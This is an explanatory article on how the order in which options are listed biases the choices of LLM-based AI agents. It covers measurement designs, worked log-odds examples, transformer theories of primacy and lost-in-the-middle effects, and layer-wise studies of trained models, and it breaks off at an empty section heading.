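# How the order of options biases the choices of AI agents

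## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, performs tasks for a user, such as searching the web, calling other software and buying things. Much of that work involves choosing one of several options, which always reach the model in some order. Position bias is a change in the model's choice caused only by where an option appears in that order.

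Suppose a user tells an agent "find me a good stapler", and a shop returns eight. The request doesn't specify a budget, a size, or how much more the user would pay for a better rating. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test this kind of errand, with staplers among its eight product categories. Their standard prompt told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked for whatever would suit a typical person. Several staplers can fit that description about equally well, but the agent has to choose one. When the options are nearly tied, even a weak influence from something irrelevant will decide the choice, and list order is always present as a possible influence. Order has much less opportunity to affect the choice when a user asks for the cheapest red stapler, because it would have to outweigh a clear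 mismatch with the request.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found an order effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study showed the model pairs of closely matched products while varying a sales sentence and the price. Over 14,976 trials, the model chose the first-listed product 56.3% of the time. When the sales sentence had little influence on its choice, that figure rose to about 65%.

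### How a language model processes a list

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It usually predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model represents each token as a vector (a long row of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Attention is the part of each layer that lets tokens affect one another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out that it is the only part that does so. For token *i*, the layer computes a score $z_{ij}$ for every token *j* that *i* may draw on, by comparing a "query" vector made from *i* with a "key" vector made from *j*. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

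$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(z_{ik})}$$

Token *i* receives a blend of the other tokens' contents in those proportions. After many layers, the vector at the word "stapler" can contain a lot of information about the price, the rating and the user's request.

The condition $k \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In a list of eight shopping listings, the model processes the first without access to the other seven, while the tokens of the eighth can draw on all seven before it. Swapping two listings therefore changes what the vectors for each listing can contain.

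Attention scores based only on content would not reflect the distance between tokens, so most models add a positional encoding. A simple version, the decay mask, subtracts a penalty $m(i-j)$ from each score, where $m$ is a fixed slope and $i-j$ is the distance. For example, if $m$ is 0.01 and two tokens 100 positions apart match the query equally well, their scores differ by 1, and the nearer token gets about 2.7 times the weight in that layer. Another common version, rotary encoding, rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

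One more component matters here. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the effect of a layer as

$$X^{(t)} = X^{(t-1)} + \text{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})$$

where $X^{(t)}$ holds all the token vectors after layer *t*. The first term is the residual connection. It carries each token's own representation past the layer, so that attention adds to what was there instead of replacing it.

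The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position of the input, so the information that distinguishes one stapler from another has to reach that position through the layers. If an agent writes out its reasoning before choosing, its notes come between the list and that final position, and they may affect the choice more than the last listing does.

A language model's architecture treats positions unequally, even though it contains no rule such as "favour the first item". Early tokens are available to all later ones, late tokens are close to the answer, and some early tokens become attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Experimenters have to measure which position benefits in a given model.

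### Names for the patterns

A primacy effect is a preference for early options, and a recency effect is a preference for late ones. In the "lost in the middle" pattern, a model uses material in the middle of the input less than material at either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues link this pattern to primacy and recency acting together, which produces a U-shaped curve when influence is plotted against position.

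These terms suit a single column of text, but "early" is ambiguous on a shop page, which has two dimensions. Allouah and colleagues arranged their eight products in two rows of four and estimated separate effects for rows and columns. This is safer because an agent may favour the top row without favouring the left side.

Label bias is a preference for an option's marker, such as "A", regardless of the option's position or content. It is easy to confuse with position bias because most tests assign the markers in order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of multiple-choice questions from "(A)" through to "(D)" and kept the labels in alphabetical order, so the answer's label changed with its position. Either change could explain a drop in accuracy at "(B)". The product pairs of Buecheler and colleagues have the same problem.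 The model replied "Left" for the first card and "Right" for the other, so part of its preference for the first card might be a preference for the word "Left". An experimenter can separate the two biases by shuffling the labels independently of the order, or by removing the labels and asking the model to name the product it chooses.

### Opening a listing and choosing one

Order can affect a shopper in the inspection stage, when the shopper decides which listings to open, and in the choice stage, when the shopper picks among the opened listings. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) describes these stages with a standard economic model of search. A shopper sees some attributes without effort but must spend a little effort to open a listing and see the rest. Each unopened listing has a reservation value, which is the payoff already in hand at which the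 shopper would be indifferent between opening the listing and stopping. The best strategy is to open listings in descending order of reservation value, stop once the best product found so far beats every remaining reservation value, and choose that product.

Mixing up the stages leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose a shopper opens the listing in slot one 90% of the time and the listing in slot five 30% of the time, and buys a quarter of the listings they open, regardless of slot. The shopper then buys the listing in slot one 22.5% of the time and the listing in slot five 7.5% of the time. Someone who recorded only the purchases would report a threefold advantage for slot one and might attribute it to how the shopper weighs products, even though order had changed only which listings the shopper opened.

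This is close to what happens with people. Ursu's 2018 study *The Power of Rankings* used a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied its hotel rankings. Rank affected which hotels people looked at, but not which of those they booked.

Tests on agents often leave out the inspection stage. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, one screenshot showed all eight products with everything the agent needed, and there were no detail pages to open. Any position effect in that shop arose while the agent had full information, the stage at which Ursu found no position effect in people. The agent saves no clicks or scrolling by favouring the top of a page it has already received whole, though attention inside the model is arguably somewhat like inspection.

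Agents that search the live web have a real inspection stage, because their own queries and clicks determine which items they compare. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies such agents. It measures their preference between sources by comparing only items that satisfy the user's request equally well, and it controls for position. This avoids mistaking the effects of a poor shortlist for a biased choice.

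### Three ways to measure it

Li and colleagues start from an ideal. Take a question and *K* pieces of text, which may be answer options or documents, and let $\pi$ stand for one ordering of them. A model without position bias is permutation invariant: it performs equally well under every $\pi$. They measure the departure from this as the gap between the best and the worst placement of the correct answer,

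$$\Delta = \max_{\pi} e_{\pi} - \min_{\pi} e_{\pi}$$

where $e_{\pi}$ is the share of questions that the model gets right under ordering $\pi$. The measure has a blind spot, because it averages over a whole set of questions. A model could get different questions right in each order and still show a gap of zero. It also needs an answer key, and a choice of stapler has none. For such choices the natural replacement is the probability of picking a given product, which ought to stay the same in every order.

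The simplest check for an order effect is the **swap test**, in which the tester asks a question, reverses the options and asks again. An agent that chooses by content names the same product both times, while one that chooses by position picks the same slot both times and so names a different product. Language models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so an answer can also change by chance. The tester therefore has to repeat the pair many times and note which slot the agent picks when its answers differ.

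**Counterbalancing** shows each option equally often in each position, so that position effects average out when products are compared. With two options, each order appears in half the trials. Eight options have 40,320 possible orders, so experimenters rotate the options through the positions or shuffle them at random, as Allouah and colleagues did in 500 scenarios per product category. Buecheler and colleagues balanced both the position of the products and which of the two carried the sales sentence. They ran each of the four combinations six times for every product pair at every price.

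Real listings differ in price, rating, reviews and badges all at once, and for these the usual tool is the **conditional logit**, a statistical model that estimates how much each attribute adds to an option's chance of selection. In the form that Allouah and colleagues used, product *j* in trial *i* has a utility

$$U_{ij} = \underbrace{\theta_j + \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \gamma^{\top} w_{ij}}_{V_{ij}} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

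Here $\theta_j$ is the fixed appeal of the product, $x_{ij}$ is a set of zeros and ones that record its slot, $w_{ij}$ holds the attributes that vary between trials (price, rating, number of reviews, badges), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The agent picks the product with the highest utility. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, the chance of picking *j* from the eight works out as

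$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(V_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} \exp(V_{ik})}$$

The coefficients in $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ are the position effects. Only differences in utility matter, so one slot has to serve as the zero point; Allouah and colleagues used the bottom row and the rightmost column. Random shuffling is essential because good products tend to appear near the top in a real shop, and without shuffling the position coefficients would include some of the effect of product quality.

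The model assumes that a slot adds the same utility to every product and that removing one option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, found that cheaper products gain more from a high rank, which gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, at least for people. An analyst can add an interaction term to let the value of a slot vary with price. Buecheler and colleagues tried an interaction term for GPT-4o on their four most influential sales sentences and detected no interaction, though with only six product pairs they could have missed a moderate one.

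### A worked example

With two options the conditional logit shrinks to something that one can do by hand. Suppose an agent picks product A over product B 80% of the time when A comes first, and 40% of the time when A comes second. (The numbers are invented.) The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B:

- A first: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- A second: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

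Write *c* for what A's content contributes and *p* for what the first slot contributes. With A first, the slot helps A, so *c* + *p* = 1.39. With A second, the slot helps B, so *c* − *p* = −0.41. Half the sum gives *c* = 0.49 and half the difference gives *p* = 0.90. (Software that codes the slot as 1 for first and 0 for second would report 1.79 for the same data, because it measures from one slot to the other instead of from the midpoint.)

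In a counterbalanced study, this agent chooses the first option 80% of the time when it is A and 60% of the time when it is B, which averages to 70%. It chooses A 60% of the time overall, so position predicts its choice better than product does. A study that reported only A's 60% average would show the agent's mild preference for A but omit the larger effect of position.

The swap test, which runs the question once in each order, also shows the bias. If the two answers are independent, the agent names A both times in 32% of pairs (0.80 × 0.40) and B both times in 12%. It picks the first slot both times in 48% and the last slot both times in 8%, so its answer flips in 56% of pairs. An agent with no position bias and a steady 60% preference for A would also flip in 48% of pairs, so the flip rate alone is weak evidence of bias. The direction of the flips is stronger evidence, because the unbiased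 agent would pick the first slot both times in 24% of pairs and the last slot both times in another 24%.

A tester needs a fair number of runs to detect this effect. The 40-point difference between the orders would have a standard error of about 20 points with ten runs in each order, and about 6 points with a hundred in each.

An agent that always picks the first option chooses A in every trial that lists A first and in none of the others, so its balanced share for A is 50%. The share is also 50% for an agent that tosses a fair coin, which means the average is the same whether choices are random or determined entirely by order. Buecheler and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model took the first option in about 97% of trials, and they left it out of their comparisons between models for that reason. They also caution that a balanced average describes how an agent behaves when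 each order is shown half the time, not a preference independent of position. In the earlier example, if a platform always lists B first, A's share is 40% and the mild preference for A no longer shows.

The size of the position term depends on the settings as well as the model. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and for a one-token answer, halving it doubles the log-odds. The same agent would then pick A 94% of the time when A is listed first and 31% when it is listed second. At a temperature of zero, the agent always gives its most likely answer, which here is whichever option is listed first.

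### Why there is no single "share due to position"

The fraction of an agent's preference that is due to position depends on how it is calculated. In the worked example, position accounts for 0.90 of a total of 1.39, or 65%. If the two parts (0.90 and 0.49) are squared first, as in analysis of variance, position's share is 77%. Neither figure is wrong, and there is no convention for choosing between them.

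The deeper trouble is that any such figure changes with the products. Keep the position term at 0.90 and let only A's advantage in content grow:

| A's content advantage (log-odds) | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Difference between orders | Balanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 42.0 points | 50.0% |
| 0.49 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points | 60.0% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 75.1% | 19.7 points | 84.9% |
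| 4 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 3.6 points | 97.5% |

The agent is the same in every row, but position explains all of its systematic preference between identical staplers and has little visible effect when one stapler is good and the other is broken. A statement such as "order accounts for half of the agent's choices" is therefore meaningless without a description of the options, and a seller or an auditor can raise the figure by picking more evenly matched products or lower it by picking less evenly matched ones.

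On a large English multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 points with the position of the correct answer when it answered directly and without examples. They take small gaps in large models as a sign that scale reduces position bias, which may well be right. But a model that knows most of the answers is near the bottom row of the table, where even a sizeable position term has almost no effect on its choices. The result is reassuring for questions with one clear answer, but it is much weaker evidence about choices among similar options, such as eight decent staplers.

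A position term in log-odds, reported with the range of products used to estimate it, is easier to compare across studies than a percentage. Some researchers instead convert the effect into money by calculating the price increase that would cancel a slot's advantage. This is easier to interpret, but it also depends on how strongly the model reacts to price.

### When following the order is reasonable

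The order of options says nothing about their quality when an experiment shuffles them, but outside the laboratory somebody has usually sorted the list. If a shop puts its most reliable staplers first and the listings do not show reliability, a sensible buyer takes the order into account. For example, if the better of two similar-looking products is listed first 70% of the time, a buyer who always picks the first gets the better one 70% of the time, compared with half the time for a buyer who ignores the order.

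Fong and colleagues put both possibilities into their search model. The reservation value of a listing at rank *r* is

$$z = a + \mu_r + \zeta\!\left(\frac{c_r}{\sigma_r}\right)\sigma_r$$

where *a* is what the shopper can see for free, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and spread that the shopper expects of the hidden quality at that rank, $c_r$ is the cost of opening a listing there, and $\zeta$ is a function that falls as the cost rises. Rank can lower a listing's value because it takes more effort to reach (a higher $c_r$) or because the shopper expects less of it (a lower $\mu_r$). The behaviour looks the same either way.

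Their experiment separated the two. Each of 961 people made ten choices, each from a list of ten products. Every product had a visible bonus and a hidden one that people could reveal by giving up a point. One group got lists sorted roughly by the hidden bonus and had to discover this for themselves. Another got randomly ordered lists and was told nothing about the order. A third also got random lists but was told that the order was random, which should remove any reason to expect better products at the top.

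People in all three groups favoured products near the top of the list. In both random groups, moving a product down one place reduced its clicks as much as cutting its visible bonus by about 0.3 points. In the sorted group, the equivalent cut was 0.55 points. So people favoured the top even when told that the order meant nothing, and favoured it more when the order was informative. The people with sorted lists got better at finding high hidden bonuses as the rounds went on, and they earned more by following the order.

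In a follow-up, the lists began sorted and then became random without notice, but the stronger bias towards the top persisted for several rounds. Short experiments that shuffle a list without telling anyone therefore pick up habits from the old ranking, and may count them as search costs, the effort of looking through the options. Ursu attributed the Expedia result to search costs, though she had other evidence besides the shuffling. Whether the bias comes from habit or search costs affects predictions of how much consumers lose when a platform starts pushing worse products to the top. In simulations by Fong and colleagues, search costs estimated from a short experiment predicted a 3.3% loss, while a model that let people learn predicted 0.84%.

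The same ambiguity applies to AI agents. Random shuffling can show that order changed the pick, but not why. A model might favour the first slot because of how attention works, or because it learned from its training text that ranked lists tend to put the best item first. In the second case, it would be applying a fair rule of thumb in the wrong setting. As with the informed group, it is easy to tell the agent that the order is random and see whether the preference goes away. If it does, the agent was treating rank as evidence. If it stays, the effect is probably an artifact, although a model can also fail to act on what it has been told.

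Even if a preference for higher-ranked options began as a good rule, it remains one only when the list is sorted by something the user cares about and the rank adds to what the listings already show. Rank is less useful to an agent that can see every price, rating and specification than to a person who has opened one page out of ten. People in the experiment corrected their choices after several rounds with a new ranking, but an agent that starts each task without a memory of the last one can't learn this way.

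## Theory: why a transformer treats early, middle and late items differently

A transformer's answer comes from the vector at the final position, so explaining position bias requires working out how much each earlier token contributes to that vector. For a single layer, the attention weights give these shares directly. The calculation gets harder with depth because, by the second layer, the vector at token 3 already contains information from tokens 1 and 2, and any token that attends to token 3 receives some of that information too.

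Theorists call a token's share, added up over all layers, its influence. Three theories from 2025 and 2026 give different values for it, mainly because they include different parts of the transformer.

### Attention on its own favours the first token

Wu and colleagues treat the causal mask as a graph whose nodes are tokens, with an arrow from token *j* to token *i* if *i* can attend to *j*. Information travels along chains of arrows, one step per layer. A step can stay at the same token because a token can attend to itself. They calculate the influence of *j* on *i* by multiplying the attention weights along each chain from *j* to *i* and adding the products. Their model has no residual connection, so each layer replaces a token's vector with a mix of the vectors of the tokens it attends to.

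Suppose, for illustration, that each token in a four-token input attends equally to itself and every token before it. Token 1 draws only on itself, token 2 draws half from each of the first two tokens, token 3 a third from each of the first three, and token 4 a quarter from each of the four. After one layer, then, token 4 has no position bias.

In the second layer, token 4 again takes a quarter from each token, but those tokens are now blends. Token 1 makes up all of the blend at token 1, half of the blend at token 2, a third at token 3 and a quarter at token 4. Its influence on token 4 is therefore

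$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.52$$

The same method gives 0.27 for token 2, 0.15 for token 3 and 0.06 for token 4. This is a primacy effect that does not depend on the content of the tokens. Four chains lead from token 1 to token 4, while only one leads from token 4 to itself.

Wu and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the first token's influence on every token approaches 1. They assume that the matrices producing the queries and keys stay bounded, and that the matrices transforming content do not make it grow without limit from layer to layer. Attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so every weight that the mask permits is at least some small positive number $\epsilon$. At each layer, every later token takes at least that much from token 1. Token 1 can draw only on itself, so it never takes anything in return. After *t* layers,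 the influence of token *j* is at most

$$C\,(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon)^{t}$$

where *C* is a constant below 1. The limit falls faster for later tokens because each has more tokens ahead of it taking a share.

Other masks change how fast influence collapses or which tokens it collapses onto. A sliding window, which lets each token draw on only a fixed number of recent tokens, slows the collapse, but influence still ends up on the first token. If the mask lets every token in the input draw on all the tokens in an opening block, influence collapses onto that block, and each token in it keeps some. Wu and colleagues suggest that attention sinks arise from the same structure.

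### Distance penalties favour nearby tokens

The decay mask works against this within a layer, because it shrinks the weight of a token at distance *x* by a factor of about $e^{-mx}$. But a distant token also has more chains leading from it. For a network of *t* + 1 layers, Wu and colleagues show that influence is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first term, which counts the chains, grows with distance while the penalty term shrinks, so their product peaks roughly $t/(e^{m}-1)$ tokens back. With a slope of 0.01 and *t* = 24, the peak is about 2,400 tokens back, so in a shorter prompt influence rises all the way to the beginning. A slope of 0.1 brings the peak to about 230 tokens back. These figures are only a rough guide, because the constant factors depend on the content and can compound from layer to layer. It is more useful to know that adding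 layers favours earlier tokens and a steeper penalty favours later ones.

Wu and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for rotary encoding under narrower assumptions. The main version of their result assumes that the model uses only its slowest-rotating dimensions, that matching queries and keys start out nearly aligned, and that these dimensions rotate less than half a turn over the whole input. They rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the bias towards nearby tokens is much weaker than with a decay mask.

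They tested these predictions on small attention-only networks. Each input contained eight labelled items and then a query, and the network had to give the label of the matching item. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. For the test, the researchers put identical items in two positions and ran the test twice, counting a different one of the two labels as correct each time. The networks favoured the first position, and this preference grew with the number of layers. Both encodings reduced it, and the decay mask reduced it more. A U-shape appeared only when the training data instead favoured both ends.

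### The dispute over collapse

The predicted collapse also occurs in networks of practical depth. With uniform attention and no residual connections, a 24-layer network reading 2,048 tokens would take 99.99% of its final vector from the first token. A shopping agent built this way would have almost no information about any stapler on the page.

Large language models plainly do better than that, and Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the difference to residual connections. They describe each layer as a mixture,

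$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t\, A^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights, *I* stands for every token keeping its own vector, and $\lambda_t$ is attention's share of the result. Multiplying these mixtures together, layer by layer, gives each token's influence. The theorem of Wu and colleagues is the special case in which attention's share is always 1.

In the four-token example, suppose each layer is half residual and half attention. A quarter of token 4's final vector then comes through the residual connection in both layers, half comes through attention in exactly one layer, and a quarter comes through attention in both. Token 4's influence on itself is

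$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.06 = 0.39$$

The other tokens get 0.26, 0.19 and 0.16, which makes a U-shape. The table adds two deeper versions of the same invented network.

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
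| 8 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

With eight half-and-half layers, most of the influence is back on token 1, so a residual connection alone does not prevent collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under boundedness conditions like those of Wu and colleagues, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of attention's shares over all layers grows without limit, while later tokens keep some influence if the sum stays finite. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 and avoid collapse, but repeating any fixed share forever leads to it. A real model has a finite number of layers, so its sum is always finite, and in practice the size of the sum matters.

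They also prove that, at ordinary depths, adding a layer shifts influence towards earlier tokens, while a stronger residual connection or a distance penalty shifts it towards later ones. The proofs assume that, averaged over many inputs, a later token never puts more of its attention on the opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. In the trained models they examined, at most one in a million comparisons violated this assumption.

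The paper tests the theory on ten trained models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters, using text from three collections. It measures each input token's influence by altering the token's vector slightly and recording how much the probability of the model's predicted next token changes. It then compares the measured influence curve with three predicted curves. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The error averaged 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mixture, but fell to 0.09 when the prediction used attention shares measured separately in each layer of each model.

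An error of 0.09 is much smaller, but it doesn't prove that the prediction has the right shape. A flat curve would have the same error when compared with a curve that put 18% of the influence at each end and spread the rest evenly. The plotted curves show the U-shape, and an intervention gives better evidence. In six models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted whether the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would rise or fall. They predicted the direction correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out chance.

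These results support the residual explanation, but they don't show that architecture alone produces the curve, because the attention shares came from trained models. For models with rotary encoding, the averaged attention patterns also came from trained models, since removing the content would have removed the position signal too. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) calls the argument partly circular because it relies on attention shares from trained models.

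### A U-shape before any training

Chowdhury avoids the problem by studying networks with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention scores are close to zero and the attention weights are nearly uniform, as in the four-token example. Rotary encoding makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector with the same distribution. The calculation assumes a wide network and leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens separately.

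One way to understand his result is to trace information backwards from the final token. At each layer, the trace stays where it is with probability $1-\alpha$, which represents the residual connection. Otherwise it jumps to a random position at or before the current one. Let *x* run from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. Each jump multiplies *x* by a random number between 0 and 1, so repeated jumps pile up near the start. After *H* layers, the density of influence at *x* is

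$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^{H}\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\alpha^{r}(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term is the chance that the trace never jumps, and $\delta$ marks a spike at the final token. The sum covers traces with *r* jumps and is highest at the start, then falls slowly towards the end, so influence is lowest just before the spike.

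Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding barely changed the curve. Untrained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 gave similar curves.

He then compared the untrained Qwen2 with the fully trained version on 200 texts. The U-shape remained, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also spread the spike at the end over the last 10–15% of the text and added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

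In a separate run, he trained a new copy for 100 steps and measured influence at every step. Peaks appeared within about 50 steps, but the influence of the middle never rose, and it fell relative to that of the final token. The run used about 205,000 tokens from 50 documents, a tiny fraction of what real pretraining uses. It shows that the U-shape survives the start of training. The comparison with the finished model is better evidence of what training leaves in place.

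Even that comparison has a weakness, because Chowdhury measured how each input token affects the sum of the model's scores for all possible next tokens. This sum can stay the same when the choice changes, for example if the score for "A" rises and the score for "B" falls by the same amount. Adding the same amount to every score changes the sum without changing any probability. He argues that the sum is a fair substitute in an untrained network, where a token's position scales all of its effects equally, but nothing guarantees this after training. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the probability of a predicted token, which is closer to a choice.

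Chowdhury also exaggerates the weakness of the middle when he calls it a "dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$. For 24 layers that is about 4 × 10⁻²³, while the ratio he measured before training was about 100. The factorial applies to traces that jump at every layer. With residual connections, many traces jump only once or twice and can easily land in the middle. He acknowledges that these mixed routes increase the middle's minimum influence.

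### Is the bias inevitable?

Chowdhury concludes that the lost-in-the-middle pattern is a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers that generate text one token at a time. But he also writes that training might overcome it and that his measure of influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy. These statements are compatible only if he means that the pattern is inevitable before training.

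Not every transformer favors the first and last items over the middle ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies the ordering assumption behind their theory. Token 3 puts 98% of its attention on token 2, and token 2 puts 99% of its attention on itself. If attention contributes a small share in each of many layers, and those shares add up to 2, the final influences of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. A trained model could come close to this pattern when the user asks for the middle item.

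The February 2026 version of their paper announced a proof that causal transformers produce a U-shaped bias. A later version instead gives conditions under which the U-shape appears, and includes the counterexample. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar position with different mathematics. They find that causal masking gives early tokens more routes to the output and that residual connections preserve sensitivity to late ones. But neither feature alone guarantees a U-shape for all weights, all kinds of data and all ways of reading the output.

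The U-shape can also fade even when content has no effect. In the table, eight half-and-half layers left token 4 with the least influence. In a long text, the spike at the final token remains, but with 24 such layers it would account for only 0.00000006 of the total influence.

Chowdhury makes a good case for the narrower claim that, under his assumptions, a deep causal transformer treats positions unequally before any training. Training therefore has to cancel this bias for the finished model to treat positions equally. He argues that ordinary training is poorly suited to this, because the tokens with the least influence on the output also produce the weakest learning signal. This is plausible, but he didn't test it by training a model specifically to use the middle of its input.

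### From influence to a choice between staplers

None of these theories predicts which product an agent will buy. Herasimchyk and colleagues explicitly leave the link between influence and task performance to future work, and there are several reasons to expect that link to be weak.

In a shopping prompt, the last token usually belongs to an instruction or a marker that opens the model's turn, not to one of the options. If tokens 1 to 3 in the two-layer, half-and-half example stand for three staplers and token 4 for that marker, the staplers' influences are 0.26, 0.19 and 0.16. The full curve is a U, but the part that covers the options shows only primacy. The same is true of Chowdhury's formula, which slopes downwards until its final spike. If an agent favours the last stapler, the cause has to be something else, such as a distance penalty or the wider spike that Chowdhury found after training.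 In his 2,048-token inputs, that spike covered roughly the last 200 to 300 tokens, enough for several short listings.

In Chowdhury's formula, a listing's influence also depends on where the list sits in the prompt. Suppose a 24-layer network has an attention share of 10% per layer and reads a 360-token prompt, with the first listing at token 20 and the last at token 340. A token in the first listing then has about 12 times the influence of one in the last. If 3,000 tokens of instructions are added before the list, the ratio drops to about 1.13, because both listings are now near the end of the prompt. The attention share and the prompts are invented for illustration. A result about long texts therefore can't be applied directly to a list of eight products, and the same list could produce a different bias in a different agent.

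Influence measures how much the output would change if a token changed, not whether the token helps or hurts the option it describes. If the first listing mentions that the stapler jams, the listing's greater influence may make the agent more likely to reject that stapler. A primacy effect in influence is therefore not the same as a preference for the first product.

The largest omission is the content of the options. Changing a token can affect the output through the information that the token passes on or by changing how much attention other tokens receive. Chowdhury calls these the value pathway and the score pathway, and his calculation drops the score pathway because it vanishes in a wide network with random weights. But a trained model needs the score pathway to pick out the red stapler when the user asks for a red one, so his theorem can't rule out a trained model that finds the right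 product equally well in every slot. The architecture's unequal treatment of positions may still change which of several closely matched staplers the model picks, but none of the three theories calculates how much it would shift the log-odds.

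## Inside trained models: architecture or training?

The theories describe how the architecture affects information, but every model that an agent uses has also learned from text that has its own ordering patterns. A preference for the first stapler could come from the causal mask, from web pages that list the best item first, or from both. Inspecting a trained model shows how it treats positions but usually can't separate these causes. To separate them, researchers have to train models themselves and change either the architecture or the data.

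### What each layer relies on

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position matters at each layer of four models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. Their method, layer conductance, starts with zeros in place of the word vectors and gradually turns them into the real input. Along the way it tracks how the vector at each position changes and how much that change affects the model's score for the next token:

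$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is the *d*-th number in the vector at position *s* and layer $\ell$, *f* is the score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (zeros) to 1 (the real input).

Some words matter more than others wherever they appear. To cancel this out, the researchers slid a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once in each of the ten positions. They calculated the share of importance that fell on the first two positions and the share that fell on the last two. Without position bias, each share would be 20%.

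In the early layers, the last two positions had a share of about 30–40%. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer almost all of it was on the last word. The share of the first two positions was highest in the early layers, at more than 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but it stayed low in every layer of Phi-2.

This need not contradict the theoretical result that depth favours early tokens, because the two measure different things. Conductance attributes importance to the position that holds information at a given layer, not to the word the information came from. By a late layer, the vector at the last position may contain a lot of information about the first word, but conductance attributes it to the last position. In the final layer, all conductance goes to the last position because the model predicts from that vector alone. The rise in recency therefore shows information collecting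 at the position used for prediction, which is weak evidence of a preference for recent words. The early layers are a better guide because they have mixed the words less.

The pattern barely changed with the text. Rahimi and colleagues used eight texts from stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, plus one story with its words shuffled, and the position profiles correlated above 0.99. This correlation is more informative in early layers, where no single position dominates, than in late layers. For example, two late-layer profiles could both put 70% on the last of ten words, while one gives the first word 10% and the other gives it 2%, with the rest spread evenly. They would still correlate at 0.99, although only one has a primacy effect.

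Shuffling the words also doesn't change the model's weights, so a bias learned in training would persist just as an effect of the mask would. Rahimi and colleagues mostly call the pattern "model-internal", which fits the evidence, but they are wrong to say that the shuffled text confirms an "architectural origin".

Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy, as Chowdhury did with Qwen2, is better suited to this. The peaks he found at the joins between documents must come from training, because the untrained copy had none. He also reports a smaller U-shape between one join and the next. If that holds for shop pages, a price in the middle of a long listing might count for less than one near its start or end, wherever the listing appears on the page.

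### Attention depends on place as well as relevance

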